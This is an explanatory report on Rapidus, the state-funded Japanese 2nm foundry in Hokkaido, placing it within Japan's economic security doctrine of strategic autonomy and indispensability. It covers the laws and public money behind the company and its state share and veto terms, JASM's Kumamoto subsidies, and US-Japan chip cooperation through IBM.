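# Rapidus in Japan's economic security strategy and the geopolitics of leading-edge chips

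## Leading-edge chips, Rapidus and Japan's idea of economic security

Rapidus is a Japanese company that plans to manufacture 2-nanometre (2nm) logic chips, the newest generation on the market, at a plant in Chitose, Hokkaido. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in August 2022, and the Japanese state provides most of its funding. No Japanese company has ever made logic chips nearly this advanced. The government justifies the expense mainly as economic security, which in Japanese policy roughly means protecting the country from foreign economic pressure and the sudden loss of essential supplies.

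### What the chips are and who can make them

Logic chips perform computations. They include the processor in a phone and the accelerator that runs an AI model in a data centre. Memory chips, such as DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), store data. Manufacturers sort logic chips into generations called nodes, labelled in nanometres (for example, 40nm, 28nm, 3nm and 2nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area and uses less power for the same work. The labels no longer match the size of any part of the chip.

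In 2026 the leading edge, meaning the newest nodes in mass production, is 3nm and 2nm. The Taiwanese company TSMC has been mass-producing 2nm chips for Apple since the summer, according to *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (Huanqiu 环球网, 2026), which cites the Japanese business daily Nikkei.

TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips designed by other companies, such as Apple and Nvidia, and sells none of its own. Cost is a major reason these companies don't make their own chips. Few companies sell enough chips to keep a leading-edge plant busy, but a foundry can pool orders from many designers and invest the proceeds in the next node.

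Most manufacturers have dropped out of leading-edge chipmaking as nodes have shrunk. *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* (Akabane, 2026) lists 18 companies that mass-produced logic chips at the 90nm node in 2003. According to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025), only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States have the technology to make 3nm and 2nm chips at commercial scale.

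One reason is that chips at these nodes require EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and Akabane puts their reported price at ¥20 billion to ¥30 billion each. They are so hard to master that ASML has set up training centres near its users in Taiwan and South Korea. Manufacturers must then raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, which is a slow process learned mostly through production.

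### How Japan fell behind in logic

Japan was once the world's largest chip producer. Akabane puts its share of the DRAM market at about 50% in the mid-1980s, while Negrine and colleagues put it at roughly 80% by 1987, and at 48% of the market for all chips in 1986. The slightly different dates are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the DRAM figures, but Japanese companies dominated on either estimate. Their dominance was in memory chips, whereas Rapidus is trying to make logic chips.

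The United States accused Japanese companies of selling chips below cost, and in a 1986 agreement Japan accepted minimum prices for its chip exports. South Korean companies could charge less and took market share. The yen had also risen sharply after 1985, and when Japan's asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, money for new plants became scarce.

For logic chips, the more important cause was probably the foundry model, which TSMC introduced after its founding in 1987. Japan's electronics groups both designed and manufactured chips, and saw this as a strength. Some took on contract work, but, as Negrine and colleagues recount, they wanted detailed knowledge of the products they were making, and chip designers feared that these manufacturers would copy their products. TSMC's charter barred it from selling its own chips, so designers could share their blueprints without helping a competitor.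 Rapidus is adopting the foundry model that the older Japanese companies passed up.

Six of the 18 companies on Akabane's list for 2003 were Japanese. Renesas, which supplies chips to the car industry, stopped at 40nm, a node from around 2010, and apparently has outside foundries make anything newer. Japan is usually described as "stuck at 40nm", which is almost right. Panasonic did get a 32nm process working in Toyama in 2010, but the plant went to an Israeli company in 2014. A plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, has made newer logic chips since late 2024, but TSMC controls it and supplies the technology.

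Japan's suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials kept their market share much better than its chipmakers did. Akabane, using figures from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), puts Japan's share of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2021 at 31%, second to the United States at 35%, and its share of the materials market at 48%, the largest of any country.

The Japanese state paid for a large cleanroom in Tsukuba to develop EUV lithography, but Canon and Nikon, the two Japanese companies that might have built the machines, eventually gave up. Negrine and colleagues nevertheless credit the project with strengthening Japan's materials suppliers. Hoya and Asahi Glass still supply the world's EUV users with masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), JSR and Tokyo Ohka with photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings on which the pattern forms), and Shin-Etsu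 with wafers.

### The founding of Rapidus

According to Akabane, the idea for Rapidus came from the American company IBM, which telephoned Tetsuro Higashi, a former chairman of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, in the summer of 2020 and proposed a project to manufacture 2nm chips. Higashi consulted Atsuyoshi Koike, who then ran the Japanese arm of the American storage company Western Digital, and the two took the plan to METI. Higashi became chairman of Rapidus and Koike its president. IBM licenses the underlying process technology to Rapidus.

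The eight founding shareholders were Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso, Sony, NEC, the telecoms groups NTT and SoftBank, the memory maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank. Together they invested ¥7.3 billion, less than the price of one EUV machine. Public money made up the difference, reaching ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). In February 2026 Rapidus also announced ¥267.6 billion in new funding from 32 companies and a state agency, according to BriefGlance's *Rapidus Secures ¥267B in Japan's High-Stakes Chip Sovereignty Bid* (2026).

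Construction in Chitose began in September 2023, and in July 2025 Rapidus said it had made a working prototype of a 2nm chip. *Japan’s Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (Jiji Press, 2025) gave the company's target as mass production in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, with 1.4nm and 1nm chips to follow at intervals of two to three years. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that, as of July 2026, the EUV equipment was running but no customer had committed to buying in volume. In December 2026 the company postponed its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later but kept the original date for general-purpose chips.

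### Strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability

While Higashi and Koike were working on their plan, the governing Liberal Democratic Party was developing a doctrine of economic security, which it published in December 2020 as *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan’s “Economic Security Strategy”*. The doctrine rests on two ideas.

The first, strategic autonomy, is the ability to keep people's livelihoods and the economy going "without depending excessively on other countries, under any circumstances". Akira Amari, who chaired the party body behind the recommendations, said in a speech, "'Autonomy' means understanding our chokepoints and rectifying them" (Slodkowski, *Japan to focus on supply chain chokepoints in security push*).

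Strategic indispensability means increasing the number of industries in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan. *日本の技術経済安全保障政策* (村山, 2020) traces the term to an April 2020 report from the think tank PHP, which urged Japan to use its technology to gain positions that other countries regard as vital and would find hard to replace. Within months, the phrase appeared in the government's annual economic policy and the party's work. People in the field often call autonomy the defensive half of the policy and indispensability the offensive half.

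The word "excessively" distinguishes autonomy from self-sufficiency. The party's method was to identify the industries that daily life depends on, such as energy, telecommunications, food and finance, run realistic risk scenarios for each, and look for weak points. For any critical good, the government should then ask whether Japan can stockpile it, whether a substitute exists and how many sources of supply there are. New factories in Japan are one possible remedy. The party also recommended spreading production across more countries abroad and working with like-minded partners, and it accepted that for some technologies "dependence on other countries is inevitable". A paper from the French institute Ifri likewise warns against using economic security as "the protectionist argument for reshoring all factories".

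Indispensability is even further from self-sufficiency, because a country can be indispensable only to those it trades with. In 2022 the business federation Keidanren published an article applying this logic to China. It argued that Japan should guard its technology closely but sell China as many of the resulting products as it can, so that Japan has something to withhold in a crisis. Cutting China off would give up that leverage.

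It is unclear how far indispensability deters other countries. Suzuki (2021), in *What Japan needs to do to boost its economic security*, raised the case of a country that sells Japan something essential, such as crude oil, but does not need Japanese technology. Japan would have no leverage over such a country. The objection seems right, so indispensability can supplement autonomy but not replace it.

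The government adopted both ideas as aims of its economic security policy. The Cabinet Secretariat lists them with a third aim, upholding the international order. The Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 gave the policy a legal basis.

Two episodes explain much of the appeal. In 2010, China suspended exports of rare earths to Japan after a collision involving a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets, among other things, and Japan relied heavily on Chinese supplies. Akabane treats the incident as the moment when Japan recognised that a trading partner could use trade as diplomatic leverage. The lesson was to find other suppliers and develop alternative technologies. This approach was later called autonomy, and the 2020 recommendations place rare earths under that heading.

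The second episode began in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted chip supplies around the world and car production in Japan stopped for want of parts. Negrine and colleagues note that the stoppages exposed how much Japan relied on imported chips, particularly from Taiwan. Indispensability would have been little help, since nobody had cut off supplies deliberately and there was nobody to deter. The shortage is also weaker evidence for Rapidus than its place in the story suggests. Cars and industrial machines run largely on chips from older nodes such as 40nm, so the shortage showed a need for more secure supplies of fairly ordinary logic chips. The case for 2nm must rest chiefly on the growing importance of AI and the danger of a conflict over Taiwan.

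### Which of the two Rapidus is for

Akabane applies the concepts of autonomy and indispensability to the chip industry and finds that Japan is largely indispensable in equipment and materials but lacks autonomy in the design and manufacture of logic chips more advanced than 40nm. Japan's indispensability varies by product, and EUV machines come from the Netherlands.

Leading-edge chips also do badly on the party's three questions. They go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile is a poor investment. Substitution is difficult because engineers design a chip around one foundry's process, using technical specifications that the foundry provides. Moving to another foundry means redoing much of that work. There are three possible sources, none of them Japanese.

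Japan's strength in chipmaking materials does not secure its supply of leading-edge chips. Its strong position in photoresists may give it some influence over a government that is considering cutting off that supply, but photoresists cannot replace the chips Japan would lose if a blockade or an earthquake stopped the plants in Taiwan.

Akabane initially treats Rapidus as an attempt to gain autonomy for Japan, but concludes that it will mainly give American chip designers another supplier and do little for the security of Japan's own supply. Hardly any industry in Japan uses 2nm chips at present. The companies that do use them, in smartphones, data centres and AI, are mostly American, and Rapidus set up a sales subsidiary in California in 2024. Akabane expects Rapidus to do more for Japan's supply only if Japanese demand appears, perhaps from makers of self-driving cars.

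A foundry that American companies relied on would still have some value to Japan, but as a source of indispensability rather than autonomy. The Liberal Democratic Party's 2020 recommendations call for both in semiconductors, with mass-production plants in Japan among the means. One factory could in principle serve both purposes, but they require different customers. Autonomy requires a plant that could supply Japanese users in an emergency, and therefore Japanese users whose products depend on 2nm chips. For indispensability, Rapidus would need foreign customers who could not easily take their orders back to TSMC, and it is a long way from having any because it is still looking for its first large order.

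## The laws and public money behind Rapidus and the Kumamoto plants

The government defends its support for both Rapidus and the Kumamoto plants as economic security, but it funds them through channels other than the Economic Security Promotion Act. JASM (Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing), the TSMC-controlled company that runs the Kumamoto plants, receives subsidies for part of its construction costs, while the state covers most of Rapidus's costs and is its largest shareholder.

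### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Foreign Press Center Japan's *Outline of the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2025) summarises the Act's four pillars. One supports companies that make or stockpile critical products. Another requires operators of essential infrastructure, such as power and telecoms companies, to notify the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance, so that officials can check whether anyone abroad could use either to disrupt the service. A third funds research on sensitive technologies, and the fourth allows the government to keep a patent application secret if publication could harm national security.

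Chip factories fall under the supply pillar. The Cabinet decides by order which goods are "specified critical products" (some lawyers translate the term as "specified critical materials"), and the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2022) lists four tests. People must need the product to survive, or daily life or the economy must depend on it widely. Japan must rely too heavily on foreign sources, or be likely to, a test that writes the idea of strategic autonomy into law. There must be some likelihood that actions abroad will interrupt supply. The government must also show why measures under the Act are necessary. Article 7 of the Act (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security*, 2022) extends the dependence test to a product's materials, parts and equipment, so even a product made in Japan can qualify.

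The Cabinet designated semiconductors in December 2022, among the first 11 products. The list had grown to 16 by the end of 2025, according to the government's expert council on economic security law, and ministers had approved 135 supply plans with up to ¥1.44 trillion in aid.

Even after designation, the responsible minister must approve a supplier's plan before the supplier can receive any money. The plan sets out what the supplier will do and for how long, what the work will cost, how it will raise the money and how it will protect sensitive information. The minister must also be satisfied that the company is likely to take suitable measures, for example in a supply crisis. An approved company reports every year, and the minister can withdraw approval if it departs from the plan. Support can take the form of grants to the company, interest subsidies to its lenders, or a "two-step loan",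 in which the state-owned Japan Finance Corporation lends to a bank that then lends to the company.

METI also requires most chip and equipment projects to involve an investment of at least ¥30 billion, and projects for power chips (which control electric current in cars and machinery) at least ¥200 billion. Since March 2024, new applicants have had to agree to consult METI before they transfer key technology to others or use it to expand production abroad beyond set limits.

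The Diet has amended the Act twice. In 2024 it added port operators to the infrastructure pillar, after a cyberattack on the port of Nagoya. A broader amendment followed in June 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026), it lets the Japan Bank for International Cooperation support strategically important projects overseas through subordinated investments, which absorb losses before those of private investors. It also provides for a think tank and a public-private council.

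The Cabinet Office's July 2026 summary lists two main changes for supply chains. The government can designate a product because Japan depends on foreign providers for a service essential to supplying it, such as laying undersea cables. Ministers can also ask suppliers, customers, banks and investors for information and cooperation when the supply of a designated product is at risk. These changes do not bring the funding of Rapidus or JASM under the Act.

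### Which law pays for whom

METI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 put ¥1.99 trillion into chips and related products, divided among three sets of funds, according to a METI policy briefing from May 2024.

| Fund | Amount | Legal route | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic security fund | ¥575.4 billion | Economic Security Promotion Act | Power chips, chipmaking equipment and materials, electronic components, computing capacity |
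| Advanced semiconductor fund | ¥765.2 billion, including money left from earlier budgets | 5G promotion law | Mass production of advanced chips, including JASM's |
| Post-5G and related funds | ¥646.1 billion | Research contracts with the state agency NEDO | Rapidus, research on chip packaging, help with chip design |

The economic security fund mostly supports businesses in which Japan is already fairly strong. Its recipients include Renesas, for microcontrollers, and the wafer maker Sumco. Canon, which gave up on EUV, receives up to ¥11.1 billion to build older types of lithography machines.

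JASM's subsidies rest on the 5G promotion law, which originally had nothing to do with chip factories. The government amended it, along with the law governing NEDO (the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization), and the changes took effect in March 2022, before the Economic Security Promotion Act existed. The scheme counts a logic chip as advanced if the smallest centre-to-centre spacing between the wires above its transistors is 100 nanometres or less. This limit is loose enough to include 28nm chips, which are many generations behind the leading edge.

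NEDO commissions Rapidus to develop a manufacturing process and pays for the work. Rapidus needs neither a supply plan under the Act nor certification under the 5G law to receive this research money. In 2025 it gained a second source of public money under another law, the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing.

The wider policy still shares the Act's purpose. NEDO describes the fund that pays JASM as a way to improve Japan's "strategic autonomy and indispensability", the 2020 doctrine's terms. But METI never had to apply the Act's tests for suppliers to Rapidus, so calling it an economic security project does not mean that it passed them.

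### How the Rapidus money grew

NEDO selected Rapidus in November 2022 and capped its funding at ¥70 billion for the first fiscal year, when the company chose its site and ordered EUV equipment. The cap rose to ¥260 billion in fiscal 2023, when work on the foundations began, and to ¥590 billion in fiscal 2024, when the company began installing machines. The 2024 figure included ¥53.5 billion for packaging, the work of assembling finished chips.

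For fiscal 2026 the government added ¥631.5 billion, of which ¥514.1 billion was for forming circuits on wafers and the rest for packaging, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*. This brought total research support to ¥2.35 trillion, according to Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus*. The table below lists about ¥800 billion for fiscal 2025, which is that total minus the other years.

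| Fiscal year | Research funding | State purchases of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ¥70 billion | none |
| 2023 | ¥260 billion | none |
| 2024 | ¥590 billion | none |
| 2025 | about ¥800 billion | ¥100 billion |
| 2026 | ¥631.5 billion | ¥150 billion |
| Total, 2022–2026 | about ¥2.35 trillion | ¥250 billion |
| 2027 (planned) | about ¥300 billion | ¥150 billion |
| 2028 (planned) | undecided | ¥150 billion |
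| 2029 (planned) | undecided | ¥100 billion |

The two totals add up to the ¥2.6 trillion that TechNews reported in June 2026. The research figures are limits on what NEDO will pay, so actual spending may be somewhat lower.

Research contracts alone could not cover Rapidus's costs. Its business plan, which METI published, puts the cost of 2nm at more than ¥4 trillion, about ¥2.6 trillion of it for research and ¥1.6 trillion for mass production. The company expects 1.4nm and later nodes to require at least another ¥3 trillion. It hopes to raise about ¥1 trillion in share capital from private investors and borrow at least ¥2 trillion from private lenders.

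In 2025 the government amended the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing to let the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an agency under METI, buy shares in a company making next-generation chips and guarantee its loans. A METI briefing from October 2025 presents the change as part of a plan for more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030, with about ¥6 trillion in subsidies and research contracts and at least ¥4 trillion in financial support such as investments and guarantees.

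Rapidus still had to apply through a public call, which METI held from 3 September to 2 October 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Rapidus Secures ¥267.6 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production* (2026). On 18 November the Industrial Structure Council, which advises the minister, recommended the company, and three days later METI decided to invest. The council's expert panel acknowledged that Rapidus could not yet be sure of customers, but judged its sales strategy reasonable after examining its talks with potential buyers. METI withheld the details as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

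IPA bought ¥100 billion of Rapidus shares in February 2026 and another ¥150 billion in June. The June money was for 2nm production equipment and research on 1.4nm, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). In October METI disclosed plans to buy ¥400 billion more over three years, which would take the state's investment to ¥650 billion. The plan is meant to raise the share of Rapidus's funding that comes from equity rather than debt, so that banks will lend to it more readily, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). METI has asked for the first ¥150 billion in the fiscal 2027 budget.

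Loan guarantees belong in neither column of the table. They cost the state nothing unless Rapidus fails to repay its lenders, in which case the state would owe them the guaranteed part of the debt.

### The state's shares, votes and vetoes

Reports put the state's stake in Rapidus at anything from 11.5% to 60%. Most of the confusion disappears once capital and votes are separated.

After the June purchase, shareholders had paid in ¥424.95 billion, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). IPA's ¥250 billion is 59% of that. The total public share is a little higher because the 32 companies that invested in February include the state-owned Development Bank of Japan.

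In normal times IPA has only 11.5% of the votes, because METI's terms for the shares limit its share of the vote to one percentage point more than that of the largest private shareholder. Most of its shares therefore carry no vote. The expert panel wanted managers to decide quickly, and it worried that without the limit, politics and diplomacy could make it harder for Rapidus to win customers and raise money.

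IPA can claim votes in proportion to its shares if Rapidus gets into serious trouble and talks with the company bring no improvement. The terms define serious trouble as likely insolvency, the long-term incapacity of key executives, or serious misconduct such as false accounts or false reports to the government. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) put IPA's maximum voting share in such an emergency at 40% in February, and Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) put it at 60% in June. Both figures were probably right when published, since IPA had supplied about 36% of the capital in February and 59% in June.

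The panel's aim was for the state to have two-thirds of the votes in an emergency, or as close to that as possible, because Japanese company law requires two-thirds for major decisions such as mergers. IPA is still short of that. Its position after the next ¥400 billion depends on private investors. If they added nothing, IPA would have about 79% of the capital, but if their total reached the ¥1 trillion that Rapidus hopes for, its share would fall to about 39%. (Both estimates assume that everyone pays the same price per share.)

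IPA also has a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto certain decisions regardless of its voting power. These include dissolving the company, issuing new shares, approving share transfers, merging, and selling important core technology or signing major contracts that involve it. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025) also lists the appointment of directors. That veto applies only while a private shareholder, or a group acting together, has at least 5% of the votes, and the largest private holder appears to have about 10.5%.

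The state can block a foreign takeover of Rapidus or the sale of its main technology, but it does not run the company day to day. For an economic security project, these vetoes are probably more useful than a larger share of the votes on ordinary business.

### What JASM promised in return for its subsidies

A company can receive money under the 5G promotion law only if METI certifies its plan to build and operate a plant. METI certified JASM's first plant in June 2022, with a subsidy ceiling of ¥476 billion, and its second in February 2024, with a ceiling of ¥732 billion. The two plants account for more than half of the roughly ¥2.16 trillion METI had offered under this law by October 2025, and the rest is for memory chips.

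The subsidy can cover up to half the cost of the facilities, and NEDO pays it after the company has reported on its work. At ¥148 to the dollar, the rate in METI's 2024 briefing, the maximum subsidies equal about 37% of the planned $8.6 billion investment in the first plant and 41% of the $12.2 billion eligible for aid at the second. JASM and its shareholders must fund the rest.

In exchange, JASM plans to produce for at least ten years. For the first plant, that period starts in December 2024, when the company expected to make its first shipment. For the second, it starts when the plant is complete, which the 2024 plan scheduled for December 2029. Both plants are to supply mainly Japanese customers. TSMC must support JASM while the certification lasts, and JASM aims to buy at least half of its indirect materials from suppliers in Japan.

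The companies' commitments for a shortage are limited. Under the certified plan for the first plant, JASM will raise output in an emergency, but TSMC agrees only to discuss in good faith any request from the Japanese government for more supply to Japanese customers. Both companies will honour their existing contracts, so a foreign customer that had already booked capacity would probably keep it. The plan for the second plant has the same terms.

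Under the 5G law, METI's newer rules on technology transfer apply to plans certified from 8 April 2024. METI chose not to apply them retroactively to earlier plans such as JASM's.

### Who bears the loss

The state has no shares in the Kumamoto plants and no claim on their profits. It is paying for production in Japan, and can lose at most ¥1.208 trillion in subsidies across the two plants. If demand is poor, TSMC and its partners bear the operating losses. It is less clear what happens if JASM closes a plant before the ten years are up. The published plans contain no repayment terms, but they omit anything the companies regard as a trade secret.

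The state bears almost all of the risk at Rapidus. Its research support and shares total ¥2.6 trillion, while other shareholders have put in about ¥175 billion, or 6% of the combined total. If the company failed, its shares could become worthless, most of the research money would be gone, and guarantees would add to the loss. Japan would keep some trained engineers and whatever the state owns at the Chitose site.

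The state would share in any success, since it buys its Rapidus shares on the same economic terms as private investors, and the company aims to list on the stock market in about fiscal 2031. The state gets no such return on its research funding, which is nine times as large as its share purchases. To recover part of that funding, the government is considering giving Rapidus state-owned assets at the Chitose site in exchange for more shares. These are presumably equipment and buildings that the research contracts paid for, since NEDO rather than the contractor normally owns what it finances. The swap would give the state more of any future profit, but the state would be trading assets it owns outright for shares in a risky company.

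The main protection for taxpayers is that the money comes in stages. NEDO reviews the research at set points, the expert panel recommended regular checks on technology, sales and finances, and the government must ask the Diet for new funds each year. Rapidus is supposed to start mass production on time and, by about fiscal 2029, generate more cash from its operations than it spends on them. The government can in principle stop paying if the company misses these targets, but it may find that hard. When METI decided to invest in November 2025, the minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus "a national project that must succeed for the national interest".

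## Rapidus in semiconductor cooperation between Japan and the United States

The United States, which pressed Japan to restrain its chipmakers in 1986, has since 2022 encouraged it to build up a new one, Rapidus, using technology from IBM. The Japanese case for this partnership rests largely on strategic indispensability, the hope that American companies will come to need Rapidus's foundry in Hokkaido.

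### From restraint to support

Under the 1986 agreement, the American government monitored whether Japanese companies kept to minimum prices. Japan also agreed to increase the share of foreign chips in its home market, and a revised agreement in 1991 set a target of at least 20%, as Akabane recounts.

Koichi Hagiuda, then Japan's trade minister, spoke of "a strange fate" in joining hands with the United States when he announced the two countries' chip cooperation in May 2022, according to Jeong's *"The Strange Fate" Japan's True Intentions in US-Semiconductor Cooperation*. Some in the industry still resent the old chip agreement with Washington. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry* that Yasumitsu Orii, a senior executive at Rapidus, called American export controls "too aggressive" in March 2023. Orii said that American regulation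 had weakened Japan's chip industry once before, and that Washington was again using regulation to regain supremacy in chips.

Washington's attitude changed because Japan was no longer the competitor it feared. *Japan-U.S. to boost economic cooperation, eying China* (Shimosato and Yamauchi, 2022) reported that by 2022 both governments wanted to counter China's growing power and prepare for an emergency over Taiwan. According to CSIS, American officials had also begun to see Japan as an alternative to China for making chips, despite its higher costs, largely because of Japan's excellent equipment and materials suppliers.

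Japan had pursued self-sufficiency in chips until at least the 1990s, but by 2021 its logic plants were about ten years behind. METI's June 2021 strategy therefore called for partnering with the United States to produce chips at 2nm and below by the late 2020s.

### What the two governments agreed

Hagiuda and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, adopted the first document, METI's *Basic Principles on Semiconductor Cooperation* (2022), on 4 May 2022. Cooperation is to be based on open markets, aim to make supply chains in "like-minded" countries more resilient, and proceed in a "mutually accepted and complementary manner". The ministers also listed areas to work on, including production capacity, training, research and a coordinated response to chip shortages. If Taiwan's plants stopped, the response to shortages would matter most to Japan, but neither side promised to share chips.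 The document is less than a page long, includes no funding or deadlines, and does not mention Rapidus, which did not yet exist.

On the same day, the two ministries reported that they had drawn up a joint plan to cooperate on export controls, according to a METI fact sheet (2022). From the start, one programme thus covered both helping each other make chips and keeping chip technology from others.

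Later that month President Biden and Prime Minister Kishida agreed to set up a joint task force "to explore the development of next generation semiconductors", in the words of the White House's *Japan-U.S. Joint Leaders’ Statement* (2022). The task force led to a research centre in Japan. METI announced the plan on 30 July in *New Research and Development Organization has Decided to Be Launched* (2022), which named nine Japanese universities and research bodies that would take part, "with a view toward joint research" with the United States. Press reports at the time, including Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., Japan to cooperate on semiconductors as part of new economic dialogue* (2022), described a 2nm research hub with a prototype line, which would produce chips by 2025.

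The centre opened in December 2022 as the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC). It coordinates research on circuit design, transistors, packaging and faster production, which CSIS notes closely match Rapidus's plans. The prototype line opened in April 2025 at Rapidus's plant in Chitose. LSTC also helps to create work for the plant. In one of its projects, Rapidus and Tenstorrent, a Canadian chip designer, are developing a 2nm AI accelerator for devices rather than data centres.

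In May 2023 the two ministries said they would encourage LSTC to work with a planned American counterpart, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, on technology roadmaps and training. They also agreed to share information about subsidies and to address geographic concentrations of production that make supply less secure, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement for the Second Ministerial Meeting* (2023). At a summit in April 2024, the two countries' leaders said they intended to set up a "joint technology agenda" covering research, design and workforce development, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*. In the same passage, they welcomed cooperation between private companies on next-generation chips, without naming any companies.

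These statements of intent do not oblige the United States to pay for Rapidus, buy from it or supply Japan in a crisis. CSIS observes that similar accords between the two countries often had little practical effect, though it expected more from these because of China and the pandemic shortages. The American support Rapidus has received came through IBM, with the US government's encouragement.

Under the trade deal of July 2025, the United States set a 15% tariff on most Japanese goods, and Japan agreed to provide $550 billion in investment, loans and guarantees for projects in the United States, with semiconductors among the eligible sectors. Ryosei Akazawa, who negotiated for Japan and later became trade minister, said the United States had promised that any tariff on Japanese chips would be no higher than the tariff on chips from other countries. Rapidus would then face no tariff disadvantage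 against rivals outside the United States, but it would still face one against plants in the United States, some of which Japan may help to fund.

### What IBM supplies and what it cannot

Rapidus and IBM signed a partnership agreement in December 2022. IBM licenses to Rapidus a 2nm technology it announced in 2021, which uses "gate-all-around" transistors. In a transistor, a gate switches on and off the current that flows through a channel. In the previous design, the channel is shaped like a fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In IBM's design, the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet, which gives it better control over the current when the transistor is very small.

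IBM also trains Rapidus's engineers. Rapidus sent more than 150 of them to a research complex in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024, and about 80 later returned to Chitose to transfer the process and adjust it for production, James reports. In Albany they could practise on an EUV machine, which no Japanese plant had until ASML delivered one to Chitose in December 2024. Equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials also work at the Albany complex.

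IBM cannot teach Rapidus how to run a 2nm plant at a profit, because it does not run one. The American foundry GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip plants in 2015. Making a few good transistors in a laboratory is very different from mass-producing chips that each contain billions of them, with few defects. TSMC and Samsung have experience with mass production, but in 2023 CSIS saw no sign that Rapidus could get it from them. Rapidus has to learn mass production in Chitose, where it is having trouble with the memory cells inside its logic chips, according to *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026).

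### Would American companies come to rely on Rapidus?

The argument for indispensability holds only if American chip designers want a source outside Taiwan, Rapidus can become that source, and those designers' reliance on it gives Japan some influence.

Companies are interested in another supplier. Atsuyoshi Koike, the president of Rapidus, said in February 2026 that more than 60 companies were discussing 2nm production and that about ten had received preliminary price quotations. *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) quotes Akira Minamikawa of the research company Omdia, who expects TSMC to keep most of the market but sees "plenty of customers in the remaining 20%" who cannot get capacity at TSMC because their orders are small or low priority. Those customers could keep a small foundry busy, but their needs would probably matter less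 in Washington than those of companies like Apple and Nvidia, which already get priority at TSMC.

The larger designers have reason to worry about Taiwan, but they can reduce that risk without going to Japan. TSMC began making 4nm chips in Arizona in late 2024 and plans to bring newer nodes there. Intel makes roughly 2nm-class chips in the same state, and in 2025 Tesla agreed to buy chips from a new Samsung plant in Texas. Production in the United States also avoids any tariff on imported chips. A TSMC plant in Arizona has added appeal for American companies that want insurance against a war, because their engineers already know TSMC's design rules.

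As of July 2026, Rapidus had not yet won a large order. James names IBM and Tenstorrent among the companies in talks, and says Fujitsu is considering Rapidus's later 1.4nm process for a processor in the successor to the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, around 2029. In October Rapidus announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help its customers design chips, including the American software company Synopsys. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital called this progress but "not yet evidence of commercial traction".

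One obstacle is that trying Rapidus could damage a customer's relationship with TSMC. An executive at a company that uses TSMC told Okasaka and Nussey, "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC". A cautious company might start with one minor product, which would give Rapidus practice but little revenue.

*Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus hopes to attract customers with a lower price, around $20,000 for a 2nm wafer. But customers care about the cost of each working chip, which depends on yield. If half the chips on a $20,000 wafer work, each working chip costs as much as one from a $30,000 wafer on which three-quarters work. Rapidus has not published its yield, so it is hard to tell whether the offer is cheap.

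The postponement announced in December 2026 is a further setback, particularly with American customers. Rapidus had planned a single process design kit (the specifications that a foundry gives chip designers) for all customers, but potential customers kept asking for more demanding specifications as AI advanced, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). The chips it still plans to make on time are standard ones for cars and robots, according to Design And Reuse's *Japan's Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*. The requests suggest that some designers are taking Rapidus seriously. But American AI companies would want the delayed chips most, and their other options will have improved by the time those chips arrive.

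Even if Rapidus wins these customers, it is doubtful that Japan would gain much influence. Companies like having a second source because it lets them switch suppliers, so in normal times they could do without Rapidus. Rapidus would become hard to replace only if production in Taiwan stopped and plants in the United States could not fill the gap.

In the 1980s, Japan's dominance in memory chips brought it American demands rather than influence. Japan gave way because it needed the American market, and probably also because it relied on American military protection. It still depends on both, so it is difficult to imagine a Japanese government threatening to withhold chips from the United States.

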